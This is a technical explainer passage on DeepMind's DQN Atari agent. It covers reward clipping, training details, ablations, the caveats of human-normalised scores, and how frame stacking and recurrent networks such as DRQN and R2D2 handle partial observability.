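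### Clipping rewards and errors

Some games award one point at a time and others award hundreds. Without adjustment, the errors would be hundreds of times larger in one game than in another, and no single learning rate would suit both. During training, DeepMind's program therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left rewards of zero unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.99, no true Q-value can then exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in any game.

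Because its rewards are clipped, the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one. Castro notes that rewards of 1 and 1,000 look the same to it, even if they come from very different situations. An agent trained this way learns to score often, which may not be the best way to score highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as often acceptable for learning robust behaviour, but not equivalent to optimising the game's score. Researchers still judge the agent by the original score, without discounting later points.

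Clipping the rewards does not stop a single estimate from being far off. The program therefore also limited the effect of each error $\delta$, the target minus the estimate, by treating it as 1 if it was larger than 1 and as −1 if it was below −1. This is equivalent to using the squared error for small errors and the absolute error for large ones:

$$\ell(\delta) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 & \text{if } |\delta| \le 1 \\ |\delta| - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

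Statisticians call this the Huber loss. In the example where the game ended, the error of −1.5 would count as −1, so the estimate would still fall, but by less. An error of −50 would also count as −1.

The article said it helped to "clip the error term", which some programmers wrongly took to mean clipping the loss itself. OpenAI described this as the natural reading in notes on its own implementation of DQN. A clipped loss has zero slope beyond the limit, so the network learns nothing from its largest errors. At least one published implementation performed poorly for this reason.

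### Exploration and the length of training

At first the network's estimates were useless, so the agent acted entirely at random. The probability of a random action, ε, started at 1, fell steadily to 0.1 over the first million decisions (2% of the training), and then stayed there. At 0.1, the agent took about one and a half random actions per second of play. According to Roderick and colleagues, the original program also played 50,000 random steps before making any updates, so that the network would not fit its first few experiences too closely.

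Mnih and colleagues wrote that they trained "for a total of 50 million frames", or around 38 days of game experience. These figures agree only if "frame" means a decision, each of which lasts four emulator frames. Fifty million decisions make 200 million emulator frames, which last 38.6 days at 60 frames per second, while 50 million emulator frames would last less than ten days. Van Hasselt and colleagues state this conversion as "50M steps (i.e., 200M frames)", and later papers usually give the larger number. Anyone comparing training lengths has to check which unit a paper uses, because confusing the two changes the result by a factor of four.

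With one update every four decisions, a full run contains about 12.5 million updates. A run took roughly a week on one graphics processor at DeepMind. At Brown, the original program took ten and a half days per game, and the Brown group's own version took three days.

DeepMind updated the network's weights with RMSProp, a method that adjusts the step size of each weight according to how large its recent gradients have been. The researchers chose the learning rate and other settings through an informal search on Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider, and kept them fixed for all 49 games. They thought better settings might exist, but a systematic search would have taken too much computation. Castro reports that just replacing RMSProp with a newer method, Adam, improved DQN significantly.

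The agent sometimes got worse with more training. Roderick and colleagues describe networks that averaged over 400 points in Breakout and then, after further training, only around 200. This happens partly because training makes the network's estimates of each action's value more accurate, while the agent's choice depends only on which estimate is highest. In their example, two actions are really worth 2 and 3, and the network estimates 0 and 1. Both estimates are wrong, but the agent picks the better action. An update then changes the estimates to 2 and 1, which halves the total error but makes the agent pick the worse action. Such reversals happen easily in games like Breakout, where most actions make little difference to the next few seconds and so have almost equal values.

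DeepMind tested the network regularly during training and kept the version with the best score. A published DQN score therefore comes from the best network of a run, which may not be the last one. Using the same procedure, the Brown group came close to DeepMind's result in Pong, scored about 15% lower in Breakout and scored about 19% higher in Seaquest. The group attributed the differences to the update method and the learning rate.

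### What the agent was given in advance

Mnih and colleagues listed the prior knowledge that remained in their system:

- The input consists of images, which is why they chose a convolutional network.
- The program has access to the game's score.
- It knows how many actions there are, but not what each one does.
- It knows how many lives the player has left.

The life counter is the easiest of these to overlook. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) wrote in *From Pixels to Actions*, their post presenting DQN on Google's research blog, that it received only the screen pixels, the available actions and the score. But in games with several lives, the training program treated each lost life as the end of an episode. The target for that step then contains no future reward, as in the example with the error of −1.5, so the agent learns that losing a life is as bad as losing the game.

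Roderick and colleagues tested how much it helped to signal to the agent that it had lost a life. In Breakout, scores rose much faster with the signal. The agent without it reached a similar level about halfway through training, but its results varied more. In Seaquest, a more complex game, the agent with the signal was clearly better throughout. They considered the hint reasonable, since most people know even the first time they play that losing a life is bad, but warned that many other tasks, such as those in robotics, provide no comparable signal.

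"Raw pixels" is a fair description of what DQN had to interpret, although its input was not the emulator's unprocessed output. Nobody told the network what a ball or an enemy looks like, and the image processing was identical for all 49 games. DQN had less help with recognising objects than the earlier Sarsa agents, whose features recorded each colour separately. Mnih and colleagues pointed out that separate colour channels can come close to a map of the objects, because Atari games often give each type of object its own colour. DQN's greyscale conversion discarded this clue. However, people had studied the console's flicker and corrected for it, and had decided how often the agent should act.

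### Which parts made the difference?

DeepMind tested the components by removing them, which is called an ablation study. The team trained agents on five games with and without replay and a separate target network, in all four combinations, using three learning rates for each. In another test, it replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer. Each run lasted 10 million decisions, a fifth of the usual length, and the researchers reported the highest average score from its regular evaluations. The figures below come from *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course (Brunskill, 2022). Parr gives the same results, to within one point, for the four versions with a deep network.

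| Game | Linear layer, with replay and target network | Deep network alone | Deep network with target network | Deep network with replay | Deep network with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

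Replay had the largest effect. Removing it from the full system cut the Breakout score from 317 to 10. The target network alone helped much less than replay alone in most games, although it helped more in Seaquest. Adding the target network to replay still raised scores, with gains ranging from about 1.2 times the replay-only score in Enduro to 3.5 times in Seaquest.

The linear version also had replay and a target network, according to the caption in *Nature*, so it should be compared with the full system. The full system scored higher in all five games, by a factor of more than 100 in Breakout and about three in River Raid. Brunskill instead places the linear version next to the deep network alone, which lacked both stabilising techniques, and remarks that using a deep network sometimes hurt performance. Those two columns differ in more than the network. Without the two techniques, the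 deep network was no better than a linear layer that had them.

These experiments show that replay helped, but not exactly why. Replay makes the samples less alike and lets the network use each one several times, and switching it off removes both benefits. DeepMind had also used three of the five games to choose its settings, so the games were not an independent test of the design.

Later work found other ways to stabilise Q-learning. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) proves that methods such as layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, can make temporal difference learning, the family that includes Q-learning, converge without a replay memory or a target network. Its algorithm, PQN, collects varied data by playing many copies of a game in parallel instead of storing old steps. PQN is competitive with Rainbow on Atari and can train up to 50 times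 faster than DQN.

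## What did the first Atari results show?

DeepMind compared DQN's scores with those of earlier learning programs and a human player, on seven Atari games in 2013 and 49 in 2015. DQN clearly beat the earlier programs both times. The comparison with people is harder to interpret because it depends on who played, for how long and under what rules.

### Seven games in 2013

Mnih and colleagues used the same settings in all seven games, except for a frame skip of 3 in Space Invaders. They reported training for 10 million frames. Some later summaries say 50 million, but that figure is from the 2015 experiment. During testing, the agent still took a random action 5% of the time, and the researchers averaged its scores over a fixed number of steps. The human score for each game is an expert player's median score after about two hours of play.

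| Game | Random | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human | DQN, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

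DQN beat the earlier reinforcement learners in all seven games, but Mnih and colleagues claimed in their abstract to beat previous approaches in only six. The exception was Space Invaders, where evolved players from Hausknecht's group scored higher. An evolved player repeats exactly the same game every time, so Mnih and colleagues compared its one score with DQN's best single episode. In Space Invaders, the evolved players scored 1,720 with a hand-made object detector and 1,145 from the screen's colours, while DQN's best was 1,075. In the other six games, even DQN's average was higher than the best evolved score.

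The researchers argued that this comparison favoured evolution, which could search for one sequence of moves that exploited a flaw in the game, whereas DQN had to score well despite taking some actions at random. That is a fair point, but using the best of many episodes also overstates DQN's typical performance, since its average score in Space Invaders was only 581.

### The human-normalised score

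The last column of the table uses the scale that Mnih and colleagues introduced in their 2015 article, on which random play counts as 0% and a human player as 100%:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

This gives (168 − 1.2)/(31 − 1.2), or about 560%, for Breakout and (1,952 − 157)/(18,900 − 157), or about 10%, for Q*bert. Mnih and colleagues described DQN as close to human performance in Beam Rider, which seems generous for a score of 53%.

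DQN scored below the human in four of the seven games, and the median of the seven percentages is 53%. The mean is 143%, which a reader could mistake for play well above human level across the games. Doubling DQN's score in Breakout alone would have raised the mean to 223% without changing the median.

A percentage can also be very high because the human tester barely beat random play. In the 2015 results, which van Hasselt and colleagues list game by game, random play in Video Pinball scored 16,257 and the human tester scored 17,298, so the range from 0% to 100% covers only about 1,000 points. DQN scored 42,684, roughly two and a half times the tester's score, which the formula converts to 2,539%. Leaving out this game lowers DQN's mean from 241% to 193%, but its median only from 93.5% to 93.1%. In another test, which started the games from different positions, the tester did worse than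 random play in Video Pinball, so the percentage for that game was meaningless.

Researchers still use the human-normalised score and usually report several averages of it. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for example, reports the median, the mean and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results.

### Forty-nine games in 2015

For the *Nature* article, Mnih and colleagues chose the 49 games that already had published results from comparable methods. They trained a separate network on each game, for five times as long as in 2013. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports that one run took 12 to 14 days on a graphics processor, about twice the time that van Hasselt and colleagues give.

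DQN scored higher than the best earlier learning methods in 43 of the 49 games. In 29 games it scored above 75% on the human-normalised scale, which the article counted as broadly comparable to the tester. It beat the tester in 23 games, or 47%, the figure that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers' forecasts, gave its respondents. The claim that DQN was human-level in most games is therefore true only if scoring somewhat below the tester counts as human-level.

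Tuning doesn't explain the result. DeepMind had chosen DQN's settings using five of the games, but DQN still passed the 75% mark in 25 of the other 44, almost the same proportion as in the full set.

The seven games from 2013 were all in the new set:

| Game | DQN, 2015 | Human, 2015 | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 401 | 32 | 1,327% |
| Pong | 18.9 | 9.3 | 132% |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 1,652 | 121% |
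| Beam Rider | 6,846 | 5,775 | 120% |
| Enduro | 302 | 310 | 97% |
| Q*bert | 10,596 | 13,455 | 78% |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 20,182 | 26% |

In *Learning to see and act*, the commentary *Nature* printed with the article, Schölkopf was most impressed by how little the researchers had to change from game to game. He noted that the main methods were decades old, and thought the success might come largely from a deep network's ability to approximate complicated functions, given huge amounts of data and computing power.

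### What the network had learned

The best-known example of DQN's play is from Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The agent learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball behind it, where the ball bounced around and cleared many bricks without further help. Mnih and colleagues called this the optimal strategy.

A plot of DQN's value estimates during a game of Breakout shows the estimate rising before the extra points from a breakthrough arrived. It was about 17, in clipped and discounted points, while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks. It rose to about 21 when the ball was about to break through, and passed 23 once it had. This rise does not require the agent to plan, and DQN never simulates future moves. Q-learning can produce the rise by passing value backwards, update by update, from earlier games in which the ball happened to get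 through.

A plot from Pong shows that the network could tell actions apart. When the ball was far from the paddle, the network gave every action a value of about 0.7. When the ball was close and the paddle had to move up, "up" kept its high value while "down" fell to −0.9, nearly the full penalty for losing the point. The 2013 paper has a similar plot for Seaquest, a submarine game. The value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked just before the agent's torpedo hit it, and then returned to about its original level.

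The researchers examined the network's features by recording the 512 numbers in its last hidden layer during two hours of Space Invaders. They plotted these with t-SNE, a technique that arranges lists of numbers on a flat map so that similar ones end up close together. Screens that looked alike usually landed near each other, but so did some that looked different, if the network predicted similar rewards from them. Near the end of a level, for example, it made little difference whether the player's bunkers were still standing. The network gave high values both to screens full of enemies and to nearly empty ones, since clearing the last few enemies brings a new screenful to shoot. When the researchers added half an hour of human play to the map, its points overlapped with the agent's, which suggests that the features also applied to games the agent had not played itself.

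These pictures are good evidence that the network had learned something about the games beyond how the screens look, but weaker evidence that its values were accurate. During training, DeepMind tracked the average value estimate on a fixed set of screens because it rose smoothly while the scores fluctuated. But van Hasselt and colleagues later found that DQN overestimates its values, so the rise may partly reflect growing error. The plots also don't show whether the network had learned what causes what or only which things tend to appear together, a question Schölkopf raised. An agent that confuses the two may develop what he called "superstitious" behaviour.

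### Where DQN failed

DQN did worst in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored nothing. It reached only 3% of the tester's level in Private Eye, 5% in Gravitar, 6% in Frostbite, 7% in Asteroids and 13% in Ms. Pac-Man. Mnih and colleagues attributed the hardest cases to the need for long-term planning.

In Frostbite, for example, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, and each floe adds a piece only while it is white. When the igloo is complete, the player has to reach it before time runs out. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), a critique from cognitive science, points out that the game helps DQN by awarding points for each white floe. Without those points, the agent would have to finish an igloo by accident before it could learn that igloos were worth points.

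The need for long-range planning probably explains only part of DQN's low scores. In 2013 the researchers had given the same reason for the low scores in Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. With a larger network, a separate target network and longer training, the 2015 agent scored more than five times as much in Q*bert and about three times as much in the other two, even though it still used only the last quarter of a second of play and never searched ahead. Long-range planning is also a less obvious obstacle in Asteroids, a shooter, or in Bowling, where DQN reached 15%.

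### How good was the human?

The human level in the *Nature* article is the average score of one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. DeepMind tried to keep the conditions equal. The tester used the same emulator at its normal speed and could not pause, save or reload. The researchers turned the sound off because the agent had none. They limited the random player to ten actions per second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button, so that inhuman speed would not raise its score, which sets the bottom of the scale. When they let the random player act on every frame, DQN's normalised score changed by more than 5% in only six games, and DQN scored far higher than the tester in all six.

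One player is still a small sample, and the human scores changed considerably between the two papers. In Pong, DQN's score fell only slightly, from 20 to 18.9, but its normalised score fell from 232% to 132% because the human score rose from −3 to 9.3. In Space Invaders, the human score fell by more than half. Measured against the 2013 player, the 2015 agent would have reached about 51% in that game instead of 121%.

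The human scores have since changed again. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives a human score of 16,927 for Beam Rider, nearly three times the 2015 figure, alongside agents' results from 30 minutes of play. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) attributes to Mnih and colleagues a human score of 42,055 in Seaquest, about double the one van Hasselt and colleagues list from the *Nature* article. A longer time limit probably explains much of the increase. Either way, two papers that report human-normalised scores may use different human baselines. Some newer tests rely on more people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which scores agents on how few actions they need in interactive environments, has ten members of the public try each environment and uses an upper-median performance as the reference.

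The five-minute limit applied to both the agent and the tester, but it could hide differences between them. In Enduro, a racing game, DQN scored 302 with the limit. In the ablation study, which had no five-minute limit, it scored 1,006 after only a fifth of the training. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) explain in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that a good agent never loses in easy games like this, so its score depends mostly on how long the test lasts. DQN's 97% in Enduro therefore means that it collected points about as fast as the tester, but doesn't show which of them would have lasted longer.

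Toromanoff and colleagues call the usual human reference score a beginner's. When that score counts as 100%, they found that the median world record is about 4,400%. In Breakout, DQN's score falls from 1,327% to 49% if the tester's score is replaced by the 825-point record listed by Hausknecht and colleagues. This criticism applies more to later claims of superhuman play than to the 2015 article, which claimed only the level of a professional tester. People also set their records over several hours, with far more than two hours' practice. Still, the choice of reference can make a large difference. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists an agent whose mean score is above 11,000% on the usual scale but 77% when world records define 100%.

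Another objection is that DQN needed far more practice than a person does. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* puts its experience at 924 hours per game, almost 500 times the tester's, even before counting replayed steps. After two hours of Frostbite, an improved version of DQN scored below 3.5% of the human level, while random play would have earned about 1.5%. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video, then scored 7,810 and 6,710 within 15 to 20 minutes of playing. The tester's average was 4,335. The trial was informal and compared individual games with an average, but the difference in learning speed is too large for that to matter much.

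One reviewer of that paper replied that people and DQN may not be doing the same task. A person starting Frostbite already knows about ice, jumping and falling into water, and has usually played other video games, while DQN starts from random weights and has to learn to recognize what is on the screen as well as how to play. On that view, 38 days of play is not obviously slow. Still, the 2015 scores measure how well DQN played after long training, not how quickly it learned. Researchers later tested learning speed directly with the Atari 100k benchmark. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), it allows an agent 1.85 hours of play per game, close to what the tester had.

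## How do agents deal with what one screen does not show?

In Pong, one screen shows where the ball is, and two screens show where it is going. If the ball's horizontal position is $x_{t-1}$ on one screen and $x_t$ on the next, and the screens are $\Delta$ seconds apart, its horizontal velocity is

$$v_t = \frac{x_t - x_{t-1}}{\Delta}$$

as long as it has not bounced in between. An agent that receives only the newest screen has to give the same action values to an approaching ball and a departing one. Other games have the same problem. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, mention the drifting ice in Frostbite and the ball in the basketball game Double Dunk.

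DQN infers the velocity of objects from a stack of recent screens. Hausknecht and Stone instead gave the network one screen at a time and a memory that it updates at every step.

### A short window on the past

A frame stack holds a fixed number of the agent's most recent screens, so at each decision the newest screen replaces the oldest. With a frame skip of 4, the oldest and newest of four stacked screens are three decisions apart, which is 12 emulator frames, or 0.2 seconds. The stacks of three and five screens that also worked for Mnih and colleagues span 8 and 16 frames. The exact length plausibly mattered little if the stack mainly serves to show motion, since two screens give a velocity and a third shows whether it has changed.

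The network detects motion with its ordinary filters. Each filter in DQN's first layer has a separate 8 by 8 block of weights for each of the four screens. If the weights are positive on the left side of the older block and on the right side of the newer one, the filter responds most strongly to a bright object moving right. In practice, motion detection seems to start a little later in the network. When Hausknecht and Stone examined a DQN that had learned Pong from ten stacked screens, most first-layer filters detected only the paddle. Second-layer filters began to respond to a ball moving in a particular direction, and nearly all third-layer filters responded to the ball and paddle together, such as when the ball bounced off the paddle.

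Hausknecht and Stone could not identify any game among the 49 in DeepMind's 2015 article that was still partially observable when the agent saw four screens. Their one clear example of such a game was Blackjack, which hides the dealer's cards, but ALE did not support it at the time.

This judgement about the games was not tested by experiment, and taken strictly it is too generous. Bellemare and colleagues found that predicting the position of Pong's irregular paddle requires the last 18 actions, and DQN's stack contains no actions. Castro likewise argues that frame skipping and stacking only help the agent cope with a POMDP. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark that includes versions of Breakout and Boxing with parts of the state hidden, also classes the default Atari setting as partially observed. Still, DQN's strong results in Pong show that an agent can score well even when its stack omits part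 of the state.

### What a window cannot hold

Some tasks depend on events that happened much earlier. Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025) distinguish two quantities in *Beyond Sliding Windows*. The number of recent observations an agent needs if it has to keep all of them in order is $k^*$, and the number it needs if it can choose which ones to keep is $\kappa$.

Their main example is the T-maze, a memory test from neuroscience. The agent sees a coloured signal at the start, walks down a grey corridor, and at the junction has to turn towards the goal of that colour. In a maze of length 16, a frame stack has to hold 16 observations, so $k^* = 16$. Only the signal and the current view matter, so $\kappa = 2$. If the stack is one observation too short, the signal drops out just before the agent needs it, and the agent can only guess. In another version, the agent has to find its own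 way and may stop or turn back. No fixed window is guaranteed to be long enough for this version, because the agent may take more steps than the window holds.

A longer window gives the network more input to process and more weights to learn. At 15 decisions per second, a minute of Atari play is 900 screens, or about 6.4 million pixel values for a single decision. If DQN received them all, the 32 filters in its first layer would need 8 × 8 × 900 × 32 ≈ 1.8 million weights, more than the entire original network has. The designer would also have to know in advance that a minute was enough.

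Memory can't supply information that the agent never received. In Blackjack, earlier screens don't show the dealer's hidden card, so even the best possible agent can only estimate the odds.

### The deep recurrent Q-network

Hausknecht and Stone changed DQN as little as possible, so that any difference in the scores would come from the memory. Their deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN) receives one 84 by 84 screen per step and reduces it to 3,136 numbers with three convolutional layers, as DQN does. It then replaces DQN's fully connected layer of 512 units with a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer of the same size. A final linear layer turns the LSTM's output into one Q-value per action.

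The LSTM keeps a list of numbers, $c_t$, from one step to the next. In its standard form, it updates them as follows:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = u_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the lists number by number. The candidate $g_t$ is new content that the layer might store, and $h_t$ is the layer's output. The gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory stays, $i_t$ controls how much new content enters, and $u_t$ controls how much of the result the layer outputs. All three gates contain values between 0 and 1. The layer computes the gates and the candidate from the current screen's features and its own previous output $h_{t-1}$. A number in the memory does not change if its $f$ stays at 1 and its $i$ stays at 0. If its $f$ is 0.9 at every step, about 35% of the original number remains after ten steps.

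This is enough for Pong, because the layer can store something about the ball's position on one screen and combine it with the position on the next. Its memory then contains the ball's velocity, which no single screen shows. Hausknecht and Stone found individual LSTM units that responded when the agent missed the ball, when the ball bounced off a paddle, or when it bounced off a wall.

A standard LSTM layer of the size DRQN used has about 7.5 million weights, against 1.6 million in the fully connected layer it replaced. It has more because it computes four lists of numbers where a fully connected layer computes one, and it also takes its own previous output as input. DRQN therefore had more capacity as well as a memory, and a difference in score could come from either.

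The position of the LSTM also mattered. In a trial on Beam Rider, replacing the fully connected layer with the LSTM gave an improvement of 709%, compared with 418% when the LSTM came after that layer. Hausknecht and Stone thought this was because the LSTM had direct access to the convolutional features. They also tried giving the network stacks of four screens, which should have let the convolutional layers measure velocity and the LSTM remember other things. This version scored no better on the games they examined, possibly because the larger network overfitted its past experience.

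### Teaching a network what to remember

An ordinary DQN update can use a single stored step, but a recurrent network can't learn what to remember from one step, because the benefit of remembering something only appears later. DRQN therefore trains on several consecutive steps, using backpropagation through time. The program runs the network over ten successive screens, passing the memory along, and computes a Q-learning error at each step. It then traces each error back through the earlier memories. If the estimate at the tenth step was wrong because the network had failed to store something at the third, the update can change what it stores there.

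Ten decisions span 36 emulator frames from first to last, or 0.6 seconds, so training can directly reward the network only for remembering things for about that long. The network may still learn to remember for longer, since Hausknecht and Stone cite work on text showing that LSTMs can apply what they learn on short sequences to longer ones.

Experience replay creates a further difficulty, because a randomly chosen piece of an old game starts in the middle, and the network needs some memory to start with. Hausknecht and Stone considered two solutions:

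- **Replaying whole episodes.** The program picks a game at random and trains on it from beginning to end, carrying the memory forward. The memory is always appropriate, but successive updates use neighbouring screens, which is what random sampling was supposed to prevent.
- **Replaying random segments.** The program picks a random point in a random game, sets the memory to zero, and trains on the next ten steps. The samples are more varied, but the network begins every segment with an empty memory, and it is harder for it to learn anything that takes more than ten steps.

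Both worked, with similar scores across a set of games, so Hausknecht and Stone used random segments for all their reported results.

DRQN also trained more slowly than DQN. On the same graphics processor, a backward pass took 77 milliseconds for DRQN with ten steps, against about 14 for a DQN with four stacked screens. Over 10 million updates, the backward passes alone would take nine days instead of a day and a half. DRQN chose actions slightly faster, in 2.5 milliseconds instead of 4, because its first layer processed only one screen.

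### Flickering Pong

Four screens appeared to be enough for ordinary Atari games, so Hausknecht and Stone needed a game that required more. In Flickering Pong, each screen the agent receives has a 0.5 probability of being completely blank and is otherwise fully visible.

Two visible screens are the minimum for a velocity. In a window of four screens there are $2^4 = 16$ equally likely patterns of visible and blank. One has no visible screen and four have exactly one, so the velocity is missing from 5 of 16 windows, or 31%. In a window of ten screens, the share is

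$$\frac{1 + 10}{2^{10}} = \frac{11}{1024} \approx 1\%$$

At 15 decisions per second, an agent with four screens would have too few visible screens to measure the ball's velocity almost five times a second, while an agent with ten would have too few about once every six seconds. Even with two visible screens, velocity is harder to calculate than in ordinary Pong, because the same change in position means a different speed depending on how many blank screens lie between the two.

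DRQN scored 12.1 in Flickering Pong, meaning it won by about 12 points on average, while DQN scored −9.9. Hausknecht and Stone say both networks had the same length of history, with ten stacked screens for DQN and ten steps of backpropagation for DRQN. But their table of scores lists only "DQN", without its stack length. If DQN used the usual four screens, its shorter history would explain part of the gap.

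DRQN also generalized beyond its training on Pong with half the screens blank. When Hausknecht and Stone tested it with fewer blank screens, its score rose, and with every screen visible it played almost perfectly.

### Results on the other games

Pong turned out to be unusual when Hausknecht and Stone tested nine more games, both in their ordinary form and with flickering screens. They trained separate agents for each. An asterisk marks a statistically significant lead over the other agent.

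| Game | DRQN, ordinary | DQN, ordinary | DRQN, flickering | DQN, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,020 | 1,070 | 1,032 | 1,010 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 6,923* | 618 | 1,686* |
| Bowling | 62 | 72 | 65.5 | 57.3 |
| Centipede | 3,534 | 3,653 | 4,319 | 5,268 |
| Chopper Command | 2,070 | 1,460 | 1,330 | 1,450 |
| Double Dunk | −2 | −10 | −14 | −16.2 |
| Frostbite | 2,875* | 519 | 414 | 436 |
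| Ice Hockey | −4.4 | −3.5 | −5.4 | −4.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,048 | 2,363 | 1,739 | 1,824 |
| Pong | – | – | 12.1* | −9.9 |

In the ordinary games, DRQN clearly beat DQN only in Frostbite, where it scored 2,875 against 519 because after about 12,000 episodes it learned to finish the first level reliably. It did clearly worse only in Beam Rider, where it scored less than half as much as DQN. Hausknecht and Stone also count Double Dunk as a win for DRQN, but its scores varied too much for the difference to be significant.

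The Frostbite result probably doesn't come from remembering more, because DRQN's advantage vanished in the flickering version, where memory should have been most useful. The extra weights or a chance difference in exploration could explain the result just as well. The comparison also used Hausknecht and Stone's own DQN, which beat DeepMind's scores in five of the nine games but reached less than half of them in Centipede and Chopper Command. DRQN beat this DQN in Chopper Command but still scored far below DeepMind's 6,687.

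Hausknecht and Stone concluded from these scores that a recurrent network can replace a stack of screens, but that it has "no systematic benefit" over the stack when learning to play.

DRQN did have an advantage when conditions changed after training. When the best agents trained on the nine ordinary games were tested with some screens blank, both DQN and DRQN lost much of their score, but DRQN kept a larger share at every level of flickering. This may be partly because a standard DQN takes a stack of four screens as input. With half the screens blank, only one stack in 16 is completely visible, so nearly every input would look unlike anything in its training. DRQN receives a normal screen half the time, and its memory can carry some information across the gaps.

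### Keeping the memory up to date

Setting the memory to zero at the start of every ten-step training segment causes a mismatch with play, where the memory is empty only at the start of a game. The first estimates in each segment therefore lack information that the agent would normally have.

One solution is to avoid replay. A3C, which DeepMind published in 2016, runs several copies of a game in parallel and learns from each short stretch of play as soon as it ends. A recurrent version can carry its memory from one stretch into the next. But the agent discards each step after using it, so it loses the efficiency of learning from the same step repeatedly.

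In 2019 Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues returned to replay in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, R2D2, quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games. It stores the LSTM's memory along with each segment of play, so that training can start from that memory instead of zero. But the stored numbers come from an older version of the network. As the weights change, the network represents the same past with different numbers, so a stored memory gradually loses its original meaning. The paper calls this representational drift and describes the out-of-date memories as stale.

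The remedy is a burn-in period. Suppose a stored segment has 60 steps and the burn-in takes 20. The current network runs through the first 20 screens only to update its memory, then trains on the remaining 40. By then, much of the memory comes from the current weights. The drawback is that the program has to process screens from which it learns nothing.

Storing the old memories may not matter much once there is a burn-in. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) describes R2D3, a related agent that also learns from recorded expert play. Its developers found that storing the memories brought no improvement over starting from zero with a burn-in, so they left them out. Their tasks were different from R2D2's, but the result suggests that the burn-in can provide most of the benefit.

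With either technique, a recurrent network still relies partly on windows of past observations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that the network can update its memory reliably only if the same weights produced the previous memory, and the weights keep changing during training. The network therefore has to reprocess past observations repeatedly, and in practice programs limit how far back it goes. While playing, it can carry information for as long as its gates allow, but it learns what to carry from these limited segments.

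### Transformers and learned forgetting

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, keeps a representation of every observation in its window and calculates at each step how much weight to give each one. It can use an observation from 200 steps ago as directly as the previous one, whereas an LSTM would have had to preserve it through 200 updates. However, the window still has a fixed length, and doubling it quadruples the computation needed for these weights.

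Early transformers were hard to train by reinforcement learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues credit a 2020 design called GTrXL with making them more stable than LSTMs. They also cite a 2023 study of T-mazes, in which transformers remembered the signal over long corridors but still had trouble working out which earlier action had led to a reward, a separate problem called long-term credit assignment.

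In adaptive stacking, a method from Nangue Tasse and colleagues, the agent keeps a small stack of observations. At every step, it chooses an ordinary action and which stored observation to discard, and it learns both choices from the reward. On a T-maze of length 16, two places in the stack were enough. The trained agent then solved a maze a million steps long every time, because it had learned to keep the coloured signal and discard views of the corridor. An agent with an ordinary stack of 16 failed in the long maze because the signal had left its stack long before the junction.

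In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target that moved every 50 steps and was visible only for the first two steps after each move. Adaptive stacking with four places did better than an ordinary stack of 50 observations, which always held the information the agent needed but did not ensure that the agent learned to use it.

*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a stronger case, in which one set of agents received only the current value of a signal and another received the last 32 values. Those 32 values contained enough information to estimate a hidden variable that the task depended on. After 10 million training steps, the two sets' results were still indistinguishable, which the paper takes to mean that agents given a history do not necessarily use it. The results did change with a setting that controls how much the training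 targets rely on real rewards instead of the network's own estimates.

*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) trained simulated humanoid robots. Stacking eight observations raised the return from 77.9 to 99.1, but with 16 the return was lower again and varied strongly between runs. None of these three experiments used Atari screens, and the first two involved small tasks, so the best stack length for a pixel-based game could differ. But they show that a longer stack can make learning harder even when it adds useful information.

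### Stacking and recurrence in recent pixel tests

Frame stacking is still the usual choice for Atari. Castro gives a stack of four frames and a frame skip of four as the current defaults, the same as in 2015. Frame stacking is also common in Doom. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes it as the standard way to handle partial observability without a recurrent network.

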